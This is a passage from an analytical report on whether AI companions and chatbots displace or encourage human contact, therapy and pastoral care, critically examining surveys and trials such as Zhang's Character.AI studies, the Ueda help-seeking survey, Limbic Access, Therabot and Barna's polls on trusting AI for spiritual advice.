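To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed to ask about time with people in the first survey too. They could then have checked whether heavy users later saw people less than others who had started with just as much company. They did ask about well-being in both surveys, and those answers give displacement little support. After adjusting for earlier well-being and current use, they found no significant direct link between how intensively people had used the app a year before and their well-being in the second survey (−0.03, p = .51).

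Earlier use could still matter by leading to later use. Intensity in the first survey predicted intensity in the second at 0.42. Multiplying that by the two links above gives −0.01, the largest effect that heavier use a year earlier could have through this path.

Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing problem by simulating how much people might have used the app between the two surveys. The link between use and lower well-being kept the same direction throughout, which they take as evidence that it is robust. But it got weaker the more the simulated figures relied on the first survey. We would expect that if heavy use and low well-being come and go together, whatever causes them, and it doesn't look like harm that builds up over months.

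The people who returned for the second survey were also not typical. Almost two-thirds dropped out, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. In the first survey, those who later returned had been less intensive users and less happy than those who dropped out. The researchers used a standard statistical correction, but no correction can show what happened to the missing heavy users, who are the people we would most like to know about.

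Finally, the question about time with people measures friendship only roughly. It covered the time per day people had spent "communicating or interacting with other people in person", including classmates and co-workers. A receptionist who talks to colleagues all day but confides in none of them would get the top score. Phone calls didn't count, so a student who talks to her mother on the phone for an hour every night might get the bottom score.

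### Fewer friends to begin with

Surveys taken at a single point in time can show who uses AI companions, which helps in judging the other studies, but they can't show displacement. Zhang's team had already published one such survey, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It covered 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them donated their chat histories, which came to more than 460,000 messages.

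People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using the app, and they were more open with chatbots about personal matters. Zhang and colleagues connect this with the social compensation hypothesis, which holds that people with few human ties look elsewhere for what they lack. If that is right, much of the human contact that heavy users seem to lack was missing before they downloaded the app.

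The differences were small, though. Network size, age, gender and the other characteristics in the analysis together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in who used the app mainly for companionship. Single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to use it this way, so the typical user doesn't seem to be replacing a missing partner.

The donated chats suggest that people underestimate how personal their use is. Only 12% of participants chose companionship as their main purpose, but 93% of those who shared their chats had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship, a category that includes role-play. Emotional or social support came up in 80% of the donated conversations. These figures may not be typical, since people willing to share their chats could differ from those who aren't. The researchers also relied on a language model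 to classify the chats. Still, a survey with only a "main purpose" question will misclassify many people who confide in chatbots.

People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being, and the gap was wider among those who used it intensively or disclosed a lot. Among people who used it in other ways, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests that using the app for companionship may have lowered well-being, but the gap could equally be explained by people with lower well-being being more likely to use it that way.

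The survey is more useful on whether AI companions can make up for a lack of friends. People with small networks tended to have lower well-being, as many earlier studies have found. If AI companions could make up for this, the pattern should be weaker among people who used the app for company. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that it was. So a companion app may do little to replace missing friends, even when it isn't drawing people away from the friends they have.

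### Rehearsing a hard conversation

The best evidence that a chatbot can increase human contact is a randomised experiment in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations* (Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, 2026). The experiment addresses a common reason people don't confide: they know whom they should talk to but keep putting it off.

Researchers asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the other half used an AI for something unrelated. The people who had prepared were more likely to go on to have the conversation in real life, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

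This is better evidence for stimulation than any of the surveys provide for displacement. The researchers assigned people at random, so the two groups should have been equally brave and close to the other person at the start. They also checked whether a conversation took place, while most other studies looked only at feelings.

People who had practised with an agreeable chatbot rated the real conversation about the same as people who hadn't, so practising apparently didn't set them up for disappointment when a real mother or boss reacted badly. Dunn thinks practising helped mainly by letting them work out how to begin.

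The comparison group didn't prepare at all, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit depended on AI. People might have done as well by writing down their opening sentence or practising with a friend. If a friend would have helped just as much, someone who rehearses with ChatGPT might gain a conversation with her mother and lose one with the friend. But many people wouldn't want to involve a friend, and a chatbot is available at the moment they are nervous.

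Participants had also already picked a conversation they thought they should have, and the researchers told them to prepare for it. Left to themselves, some people would use the chatbot differently. A man who is angry with his father could spend half an hour with ChatGPT working out how to raise the subject, or complaining about him until he no longer feels the need to raise it. The experiment shows that preparing makes the conversation more likely. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on complaining, which is probably much more common.

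## Do AI confidants draw people away from therapists or lead people to them?

Nobody has shown that AI confidants draw many people away from therapists, though some users may well have left. In one American survey, 28% of AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional said they had gone less often since they started using AI. But four in five of those people were former clients, who might have stopped anyway. A chatbot can also lead people to therapy, at least when a health service sets one up for that purpose. Nobody knows whether ChatGPT does the same for people who confide in it.

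### How much therapy is there to lose?

Most people who could use a therapist don't have one, so most people who tell ChatGPT about a panic attack probably aren't doing so instead of telling a therapist. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness get any treatment, even in rich countries. Only 23% of people with depression in those countries get treatment that meets a minimal standard, and people who do seek help wait more than three months on average.

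Cost and waiting lists are only part of why people go without professional help. About 58% of people with symptoms serious enough to warrant it never seek it. Some think they don't need it, while others want to handle the problem themselves or feel too busy.

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) offers free treatment for anxiety and depression through a programme called NHS Talking Therapies. About 670,000 people a year, or around 13% of those with anxiety or depression, have an assessment and then a course of treatment, according to *Committee discussion* by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS. Many others drop out. *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos* reports that the programme received 1.8 million referrals in 2023, but only 1.2 million people came to a first session and fewer than 700,000 to a second.

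The shortage of therapy predates AI chatbots. In south London medical records from 2008 to 2018, a third of the 110,419 patients whose family doctors had detected a mental disorder got no treatment, according to *Access to psychological therapies amongst patients with a mental health diagnosis*. Nicholas Jacobson, who studies digital treatments, estimates in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

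AI can displace only therapy that people would otherwise have had. By these numbers, if the people in England who confide in AI about anxiety or depression were typical of everyone with those conditions, only about one in eight would have had a course of NHS therapy that year without it. The true share could be a good deal higher, because AI users are more likely than others to have seen a professional and so probably aren't typical.

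A shortage of therapists also makes substitution hard to see. If a therapist has 25 weekly appointments and ten people waiting, and two clients leave because they would rather talk to ChatGPT, two people from the waiting list take their places. The therapist has as many appointments and earns as much as before, even though two people have swapped a therapist for a chatbot. The two who were waiting are better off, so the total amount of human care hasn't fallen. The therapist would have unfilled appointments only after the waiting list ran out.

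AI could also keep people from seeking treatment. A man who would have gone to his doctor after a third panic attack might talk to ChatGPT instead and keep putting the appointment off. He would look like the many people who, even before chatbots existed, never sought help.

How many people use chatbots instead of therapists may depend on what therapy costs. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists* (2025) asked two groups of people how they saw each kind of help and whether they intended to use it. People most wanted emotional support from either, but the affordability of therapists also mattered, and doubts about reliability put people off AI. Obstacles to one kind of help also pushed people towards the other. If people act on these intentions, some would turn to chatbots if therapists raised their fees, and some would return to therapists after a widely reported chatbot failure.

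### The 28% who see professionals less

The most direct evidence on substitution comes from *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, by Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, which reports an October 2025 survey of 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49. Respondents came from a commercial online panel, and their invitations didn't mention AI. In the survey, 35% used AI at least one day in a typical week to "discuss or deal with" mental health concerns. Pew found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support, but its wording was narrower, and people who take online surveys for money probably use AI more than most. Seven in ten respondents had also seen a mental health professional at some point, so the percentages may not apply to Americans in general.

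The researchers asked the 511 AI users who had ever seen a professional whether they now saw one more often, less often or about as often as they had before using AI for this purpose.

| Group | People | Less | Same | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asked | 511 | 145 (28%) | 293 (57%) | 73 (14%) |
| Current clients | 172 | 27 (16%) | 101 (59%) | 44 (26%) |
| Former clients | 339 | 118 (35%) | 192 (57%) | 29 (9%) |
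| Heavy AI users | 83 | 42 (51%) | 31 (37%) | 10 (12%) |
| Other AI users | 428 | 103 (24%) | 262 (61%) | 63 (15%) |

The figure for everyone, 28.4%, does not show how many people AI has drawn away from therapy, because 118 of the 145 who answered "less" no longer see a professional at all, and many of them could truthfully give that answer whatever AI had done. A woman might start therapy after a divorce, begin talking to ChatGPT about it in March, feel better and finish therapy in June. She now sees her therapist less than she did in March, but the chatbot may have had nothing to do with it. Therapy also ends because people move house or lose their insurance.

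People without current symptoms of depression or anxiety were slightly more likely to answer "less" than people with them (30% against 26%). That fits the idea that some had recovered, though a gap this small could easily be chance. Other former clients may have misunderstood the question. Someone who last saw a counsellor ten years ago and took up ChatGPT last year should answer "the same", but might answer "less" because they were thinking of when they had counselling. Another 29 former clients said they saw professionals more since they began to use AI, although they weren't seeing one when they answered. They could have started and finished a course of therapy after taking up AI, but 29 is a lot of people to have done that.

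Leaving out the former clients reverses the headline result, because 44 current clients go more often and only 27 go less often. But this comparison is biased the other way. It excludes anyone who gave up therapy altogether because of AI, and these are the clearest cases of substitution. It also counts anyone who started therapy after taking up AI as going "more", whether or not AI had anything to do with it. Even without these problems, a gap of 44 to 27 is small enough that it might be due to chance.

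So the survey gives only a wide range. AI reduced visits for 28% of these users if it caused every "less" answer, but for 5% (27 of 511) if it caused only those of current clients. The share could be lower still, since some current clients will have moved from weekly to monthly sessions because they were improving. To find the net effect, we would also have to subtract whatever part of the 14% who answered "more" went more often because of AI.

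Ueda and colleagues also asked only AI users this question, so the survey offers no comparison with non-users. Some clients finish therapy every month, whether or not they use a chatbot. If 28% of non-users had also reported seeing professionals less often than they had a year or two earlier, the result would not be evidence of substitution.

The heavy users are more worrying. They used AI for mental health every day, for at least half an hour on five or six days a week, or for at least an hour on three or four days. Half of them saw professionals less, about twice the share among other users. They also rated AI as highly as human professionals for help with a mental health concern, while every other group clearly preferred humans. We would expect this pattern if people who come to rely on AI stop seeing their therapists.

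We would see a similar pattern if the therapy stopped first. Someone who loses a job and the insurance that paid for a counsellor might then spend an hour a day with ChatGPT and come to think well of it because it is the help they still have. Heavy users also had more than twice the adjusted odds of having thought about suicide in the past year, so they differ from other users in ways that could affect their visits. The group had only 83 people, so the margin of error on the 51% would be about 11 points even in a random sample.

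Among the 66 people with no close friend to confide in, 24 saw professionals less and three saw them more. The numbers are again small, but losing a therapist could leave these people with no human confidant.

Ueda and colleagues describe the answers as perceived changes, not observed ones, and say the survey can't establish cause and effect. Readers who see only the 28.4% figure could easily miss these caveats.

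### Young people who talk to doctors use chatbots more

Young Americans who ask chatbots for mental health advice have had more contact with doctors than other young Americans, which suggests that chatbots don't mainly serve people who avoid professionals. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. A year earlier, the research organisation RAND had put the figure at 13.1%, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026).

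Chatbot use was more common among young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.89. The shares using chatbots differ by less than that factor. If 17% of those who hadn't talked to a physician had used a chatbot, about 28% of those who had would have used one. In Ueda's survey, both current and former therapy clients similarly had about twice the odds of using AI compared with people who had never seen a professional.

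The most likely reason is again need, since people in distress tend to try several kinds of help. The survey counted any past use of a chatbot but only recent conversations with a physician, so we don't know which came first. The result does rule out the idea that young people who turn to chatbots mostly have no contact with medicine.

Of those who had asked a chatbot for advice, 63.3% had told nobody that they did so, but they may still have told someone about their troubles. A girl might describe her panic attacks to a doctor without mentioning that she also asks ChatGPT about them.

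Still, the secrecy matters for her care. Cantor, in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), describes young people using chatbots "without the knowledge of parents, clinicians or other adults". If the chatbot has wrongly told her that her attacks are a heart problem and she doesn't tell her doctor, the doctor can't correct the mistake. Users may also see no reason to check the advice, since 91.7% rated it at least somewhat helpful.

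### Psychologists see only the patients who stay

The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports on an April 2026 survey of 1,242 US psychologists. More than three-quarters had patients who discussed AI in therapy, 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional, 33% had patients who used it to help with their treatment, and 39% had talked with patients who used it to diagnose themselves.

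These patients were using chatbots to complement therapy, since they had a psychologist as well. But the survey could hardly have found patients who had replaced therapy with a chatbot. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that it captures only what psychologists learn from their own patients. Patients who leave for ChatGPT usually don't come back to explain, and psychologists never meet those who didn't book an appointment.

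The percentages also count psychologists, not patients. If each psychologist had 40 patients, one of whom used AI as a second therapist, every psychologist could report such a patient, though only 2.5% of patients would be doing it. Scientific American's headline *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI as a second therapist* is accurate, but readers could take it to mean that a third of patients use AI this way. Only 6.3% of those invited completed the survey, and psychologists with something to say about chatbots were probably more likely to answer.

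The survey is more informative about what happens when people use both a chatbot and a therapist. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed patients feeling supported or validated by one, and 41% had patients who used one to reinforce healthy ways of coping. But 36% reported patients becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% reported patients developing distorted thinking or delusions. Psychologists aren't neutral judges, because they compete with chatbots, but they see these patients week after week. Only 24% thought that patients would one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals.

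### A chatbot that refers people to therapy

All three surveys depend on what people remember or notice. Researchers could instead use insurance claims, appointment books or clinics' accounts to compare how often people went to therapy before and after they started using AI, but no such analysis has been found. The closest is a study from England that counted actual referrals, but the chatbot it studied was designed to send people to therapy.

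That chatbot, Limbic Access, appears on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies services. People can refer themselves for treatment by filling in a long web form, which asks about symptoms that can be painful to describe. The chatbot asks for the information in conversation instead, responds with encouragement, and sends a report to the service's clinicians. Habicht and colleagues (2024) compared 14 services that introduced it with 14 that didn't, according to *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, a summary by the Dartmouth research centre C4TBH.

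Referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at those that kept the web form, according to *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024), a commentary on the study of nearly 130,000 patients. Referrals were rising even without the chatbot, so if a service had 1,000 self-referrals before, the chatbot would account for about 90 of the 150 extra ones.

The increase was larger among people from ethnic minorities (29%) and much larger among non-binary people (179%, probably from a small base). Minority patients in England have long been less likely to get psychological therapy, so the increase among them may be the most valuable part of the result. Habicht's team partly credits the fact that a chatbot doesn't judge people. But a web form can't judge anyone either, as Sin points out, so the absence of a human can't explain why the chatbot did better. She suggests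 that the chatbot gave people a sense of company as they answered a long list of hard questions, which many would otherwise have abandoned.

The study was observational. Services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and those that did may also have been trying to attract patients in other ways. According to NICE, most researchers who had published on such tools had links to the companies. NICE accepted the findings but asked for independent research.

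Not everyone who is referred gets therapy. If the 90 extra people dropped out at the same rate as everyone else referred in 2023, fewer than 40 would reach a second session, assuming the service had therapists to see them. Sin questions the purpose of bringing in more referrals and warns that the chatbot may only move the bottleneck to a later stage. The chatbot may reduce the time clinicians spend collecting routine information, but that won't free up appointments, because NICE expects them to spend any time saved on better conversations with the same patients, according to its *Recommendations*.

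Despite these gaps, about 40% of NHS Talking Therapies services in England use the chatbot, at a cost of £4.20 to £6.59 per referral, according to NICE's *Information about the technologies*. In 2025 NICE approved it and a rival product, Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, for three years while the companies gather more evidence. The required evidence covers the quality of the information collected, the time saved, the costs and users' opinions. It doesn't include how many of the extra referrals end in a course of treatment, which would be the best test of whether the chatbot leads people to human care.

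A chatbot might also help people stay in therapy once they start. Limbic Care, made by the company behind Limbic Access, helps patients with exercises between sessions. In a study of patients in group therapy at five NHS services, the 150 who used it attended 42% more sessions than the 94 who had ordinary worksheets, according to a company announcement on Business Wire. If the tool caused this difference, it greatly increased attendance rather than replacing therapy. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, and people willing to try an app between sessions may be more likely to attend anyway.

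Neither tool is much like ChatGPT. Limbic Access sends people to a specific service and passes on what they said. If a woman tells ChatGPT that she can't face going to work and it advises her to see a therapist, she still has to find one, fill in the form and describe everything again.

### When the chatbot is the treatment

Other developers want the chatbot to treat people itself. Jacobson's team at Dartmouth built Therabot, a language model trained on dialogues written in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits. Their 2025 trial recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks with daily prompts, then for another four weeks without prompts if they wished, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

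Dartmouth reported that in its trial of the chatbot Therabot, depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among people diagnosed with depression. The fall after eight weeks was 7.9 points on a standard 27-point questionnaire, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial on the research blog The Mental Elf. The waiting-list group also improved, by 4.2 points, so more than half of the improvement also happened without Therabot, and the chatbot's own contribution was about 3.7 points. That is still a good result, and anxiety improved by a similarly large margin over the waiting list (0.79 standard deviations).

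The trial didn't randomly assign anyone to a human therapist, so it can't confirm Jacobson's claim that the results are comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". It compared the treatment with a waiting list, which tends to make any treatment look more effective than it is, as happened with writing therapy for trauma. Participants also knew which group they were in, and because the team recruited them through social media adverts, they may have been unusually open to AI.

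Staff also checked Therabot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, according to C4TBH's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. That is about one intervention for every four people given the chatbot. Someone who confides in a general chatbot at home doesn't have a research team checking the replies.

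Therabot wasn't replacing a therapist for most participants, because almost 75% of them were receiving no other treatment, including medication, when the trial began. The trial measured symptoms, use of the app, satisfaction and how strong a bond people felt with the app, but not whether they later sought other care. The bond was about as strong as patients report with human therapists, which could affect later care either way. Someone who has found that he can talk about his depression may finally book an appointment with a therapist, or he may decide that the app is enough.

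Later trials use stronger comparisons, with mixed results. Kuta and colleagues randomly assigned 147 adults to an AI therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or neither for three weeks. Both AI groups improved more than the third group on one measure of depression, by a little under half a standard deviation, but not significantly more on a second measure of depression, or on anxiety or well-being. The therapy app did no better than ChatGPT. With about 50 people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference, but it provides no evidence that a specialised chatbot helps more than a general one. The trial excluded people in psychiatric treatment, so it can't show whether AI affects their visits.

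In a larger test, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, Anat Shoshani's team compared a 12-week AI programme with face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list among distressed university students. Students who used the AI ended up less anxious than those in group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). But group therapy did not reduce anxiety significantly more than the waiting list, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, so the AI outperformed a treatment that wasn't clearly working. Individual therapy might have done better.

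Shoshani suspects that the AI did better because it was always available. She told ConsultantLive that the main implication was that help could continue between sessions and while people wait, "not that AI replaces therapy." That hope is reasonable, because someone facing a three-month wait would gain from help in the meantime, as long as they keep their place in the queue.

If a chatbot treats depression effectively, using it instead of a therapist may do little harm. A student who recovers with its help can give up her place on the waiting list to someone else. The danger is greater for people who feel soothed by each conversation but don't get better, since they may put off finding help that would work, and there could be many of them. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate symptoms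 who used a therapy chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. Average depression scores fell substantially within ten weeks, though some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how much. But 57% of the participants fell into a group that didn't respond. It matters a great deal whether these people went on to see a therapist or decided that they had already tried therapy and it didn't work.

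## Do AI confidants take the place of clergy and congregations?

About three in ten Americans say they would trust spiritual advice from AI as much as a pastor's, but they may still go to clergy. More than half of religious requests to ChatGPT are about a text, a practice or a holiday rather than a personal problem. Congregations were shrinking long before chatbots arrived, so falling attendance alone isn't evidence that AI is replacing them.

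### What people take to clergy

Clergy hear many of the same troubles as therapists. Word In Black, a news outlet that covers Black America, lists grief, addiction, loneliness, illness and broken marriages among the reasons Black Americans turn to a pastor. It describes the Black church as a counselling centre and social service agency as well as a place of worship. Other matters are more specific to clergy. A Catholic may want to confess a theft to a priest, and a believer who has begun to doubt that God exists may want to talk to someone who has thought about it for decades.

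Clergy have been the only helpers for some people with mental disorders. *Patterns and Correlates of Contacting Clergy for Mental Disorders in the United States* (Wang, Berglund and Kessler, 2003) uses a national survey of 8,098 people from the early 1990s. A quarter of those who had ever sought treatment for a mental disorder had gone to clergy, compared with about 17% to a psychiatrist and a similar share to a general doctor. Nearly a quarter of the people who sought help from clergy in a given year had the most seriously impairing disorders, and the majority saw no doctor or mental health professional.

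Those figures are more than 30 years old, and the share of people seeking treatment who went to clergy was already falling, from 31% in the 1950s to about 24% by the early 1990s.

Religious attendance and belief in America have fallen since then. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults who attend services weekly or almost weekly fell from 42% in the early 2000s to 30% in 2021–2023. Levy (2024), in National Geographic, cites Gallup figures that 98% of Americans believed in God in 1952 and 81% in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so it can't explain these declines.

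The decline in churchgoing also leaves less pastoral care for AI to replace, much as the shortage of therapy leaves less therapy to replace. A man who stopped going to church in 2010 and tells ChatGPT in 2026 that his marriage is failing had no priest to tell, so the chatbot could at most make him less likely to go back to church.

### Who would trust a chatbot as much as a pastor?

The most detailed figures on trust come from the Barna Group, a Christian research firm, working with Gloo, which makes technology for churches and other faith groups. Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) gives the main results.

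| View | All adults | Practising Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's | 30% | 34% | not reported |
| Would trust AI with own spiritual growth | not reported | 48% | 12% |
| Worried about AI misinterpreting scripture | 74% | 83% | 94% |
| Worried about AI starting to replace God | not reported | 65% | 79% |
| Worried about AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders | not reported | 72% | 63% |

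The 30% is ambiguous, because someone who trusts neither pastors nor chatbots could agree that their advice is equally trustworthy. The 34% among practising Christians is less ambiguous, since most of them presumably think well of pastors. Agreement was higher among younger adults, though Millennials (44%) agreed more often than the younger Gen Z (39%).

Among practising Christians, 48% would trust AI with their spiritual growth and 72% worry about it replacing spiritual leaders, so at least 20% must do both. The two views can be consistent. A woman might trust herself to use a chatbot sensibly for Bible study and still worry that her nephew will use it instead of going to church. Pastors worry about replacement slightly less than their congregations do, even though their own jobs are at stake.

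A Pew Research Center survey seems to show much more opposition to AI. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 American adults what part AI should play in various areas of life, and 73% said it should play none in advising people about their faith in God, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025). Respondents were more open to AI in mental health, where 45% thought it should play at least a small part.

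The two surveys conflict less than the headlines suggest. If 73% want AI to have no role in advising people about faith, at most 27% want it to have some role, which is close to Barna's 30%. Both results fit a country where most people reject AI as a spiritual adviser but a substantial minority doesn't.

Neither figure measures behaviour. Someone can think a chatbot's advice is as good as their pastor's and never ask for it, or think AI should stay out of religion and still type a prayer to a chatbot. Similarly, the 72% who fear that AI will replace pastors haven't reported seeing it happen.

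Headlines can blur the difference between emotional support and spiritual advice. Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026), an essay by religion scholar Morgan Shipley, cites Pew's one-in-ten figure for emotional support, but that support can be unrelated to religion, such as help coping with a divorce. Shipley makes a broader and more careful argument that when people ask AI how to cope with grief or what gives life meaning, it enters territory that therapists, spiritual advisers and religious communities used to occupy.

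### What people ask

Practising Christians use AI more than other Americans, but mostly not for religion. Barna found that 44% of them use it often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults, but asking about faith ranks near the bottom of their uses. Word In Black, citing the same research programme, reports that four in ten practising Christians use AI for prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. Both findings can be true if many use AI for religion occasionally and few do so often.

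In October 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of a year of religious requests to ChatGPT. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) reports that there were about 70 million a week, 45% of them about Islam and 34% about Christianity. Around 22 million were about studying religious texts, 16 million about practices and holidays, and a similar number about "beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance", the category closest to what people take to clergy.

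That category is broad and presumably covers both a student who asks what Lutherans believe about baptism and a mother who asks why God let her son die. The analysis also counts requests, not people, so one convert who sends 40 messages in an evening counts 40 times. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, points out that the report also leaves unclear how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about minority faiths.

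OpenAI concluded that people use AI to deepen their understanding of their faith, "not to replace it", according to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. A count of requests can't establish this, because someone who asks ChatGPT what the Quran says about debt makes the same request whether they then discuss it with an imam or no longer need to.

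The count would probably also miss the most important cases. A woman who would once have told her rabbi about her husband's drinking may now tell ChatGPT instead, without mentioning religion, and OpenAI would have no reason to class her message as religious. If AI is replacing clergy as listeners, much of the evidence is likely to be in conversations about marriage, drinking and grief that nobody has labelled as religious.

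Other sources describe religious users without showing how many there are. DeRose (2026), in *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*, for the American broadcaster NPR, calls them "a small but devoted group". DeRose's interviewees included a conservative Christian in Texas, a Jewish man from California and a witchcraft practitioner in Virginia. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* cites an estimate that about 5% of queries in a public data set of chatbot conversations were religious. It also describes a 37-year-old Muslim in Singapore who often asks ChatGPT to explain Islamic concepts, which again is closer to study than to confiding.

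*Should you heed AI's spiritual advice?* (Hunter, 2026) reports a poll of readers of the magazine *U.S. Catholic* that came closer to measuring disclosure. In it, 38% had asked a chatbot about faith or spirituality. Only 16% said they would feel comfortable telling one something they wouldn't tell a priest, pastor or mentor, and 63% strongly disagreed. These readers chose to answer a survey attached to an opinion column, so they don't represent Catholics in general. But the gap between the two answers is plausible, because people reveal much less about themselves by asking a chatbot about purgatory than by telling it about an abortion.

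### Avatars, scripture chatbots and digital gurus

Some religious products and experiments put AI much closer to the role of clergy. An art installation in a Swiss chapel placed an "AI Jesus" in a confessional box, where an avatar answered visitors' concerns with words based on scripture. Church Times reports that people engaged seriously with it and asked about love, war and suffering. People will therefore bring such subjects to a machine in a sacred setting, but the installation can't establish whether they would otherwise have brought them to a priest. Some visitors were probably just curious.

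Harvard Gazette's *It may be neither higher nor intelligence* (2024) describes a 2023 service at a Protestant church in Bavaria that replaced the preacher with four on-screen avatars, which delivered sermons and prayers written by ChatGPT. Some in the large crowd felt the service lacked authenticity, while others liked the idea that AI could make services more accessible. Because a sermon is one-way, the event tested AI as a preacher rather than as a confidant.

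Scripture chatbots are mostly reference tools. Language models can search long texts quickly. A reporter for KQED, a public radio station in San Francisco, gives the example of finding every mention of frogs in the Torah. One chatbot, Bible AI, also has a "theology mode" in which users talk to imitations of Christian philosophers.

Hindu chatbots offer more personal guidance. GitaGPT gives advice through AI avatars of Krishna, who counsels a warrior in the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026), an Associated Press story, also describes chatbots based on living teachers. The Indian guru Jaggi Vasudev, known as Sadhguru, has an app that uses a database of his teachings to answer questions, and "Digital Deepak" draws on decades of talks and writings by the self-help author Deepak Chopra.

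GitaGPT's founder, Vikas Sahu, says that many people in distress have nobody to talk to, and that many gurus want money. If that describes his users, they would otherwise have told nobody most of what they tell the chatbot's Krishna avatar. He says he gets hundreds of messages about how helpful the chatbot is, but users who found it useless have less reason to write to him.

Kripa Vaidyanathan's family in Chennai lost her 27-year-old niece in a car crash in 2024. Vaidyanathan arranged for her grieving sister to meet a well-known guru, who told the sister that the death was the work of karma and that she should use it to connect with her inner nature. Vaidyanathan found this cruel, and the family turned to ChatGPT. She said it made it easier to find peace of mind because it wasn't judging them. They have since found a compassionate guru, but his time is limited, and they can use AI whenever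 they like.

ChatGPT didn't draw this family away from the guru, who had already failed them, or keep them from finding another. But they might have stopped looking if the second guru had been harder to find.

Others may share the family's distrust of clergy. Liz Bucar, a religion professor at Northeastern University in Boston, told the Associated Press that sex abuse scandals have contributed to distrust of clergy and gurus, and that people tend to see chatbots as less likely to do bad things. Someone who would never again be alone with a priest isn't replacing one by using ChatGPT.

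### Can a machine hear a confession?

In Catholic teaching, an AI can't hear a confession or grant absolution, the declaration that God forgives a person's sins. The Church teaches that Christ gave his apostles the power to forgive sins in God's name and that only bishops and priests hold it today. The penitent must be sorry, tell the sins to a priest and accept a penance before the priest grants absolution.

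Church authorities have warned against AI in this role. Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*, cite a Vatican caution against putting artefacts in God's place and Pope Leo XIV's warning about relying on AI as an oracle. They also mention that an AI "priest" on Catholic.com soon lost its priestly status.

Under the Church's doctrine, a chatbot can't replace confession, but it might still reduce the number of people who go. Suppose a man feels guilty about stealing from his employer. If he tells ChatGPT and feels better, he may no longer feel guilty enough to go to a priest, even though he knows a chatbot can't absolve him. He might instead become more likely to go, if putting the theft into words for ChatGPT makes it easier to tell the priest.

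Other traditions object for different reasons. Many Hindus believe that liberation from the cycle of death and rebirth requires a guru, who does more than explain texts. *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (Anis, 2026) quotes Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk, who accepts that AI may help with information, training and insight but says it "can't actually transmit spirituality". The SGPC, a Sikh body that manages many of the faith's temples in India, has banned the use of generative AI to depict the Sikh gurus and scriptures, according to Asia Times (2026), though that ban concerns reverence more than counselling. Simon Cross, the Church of England's AI adviser, thinks strict top-down rules would suit his church badly and prefers principles that local congregations can apply.

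Most Protestants believe they can confess directly to God, so their objections are less about who has the power to forgive. Meisha Dawson, who is training for the ministry, told Word In Black that the Holy Spirit is supposed to guide believers and that AI is not a vehicle for it. The Rev. Ronald Covington of Maryland grants that AI may be better informed than some pastors, but for personal guidance he wants a godly person who "knows you as a person". The objection that AI lacks this personal knowledge doesn't depend on theology, and it would also apply to a pastor who had never met the person seeking guidance.

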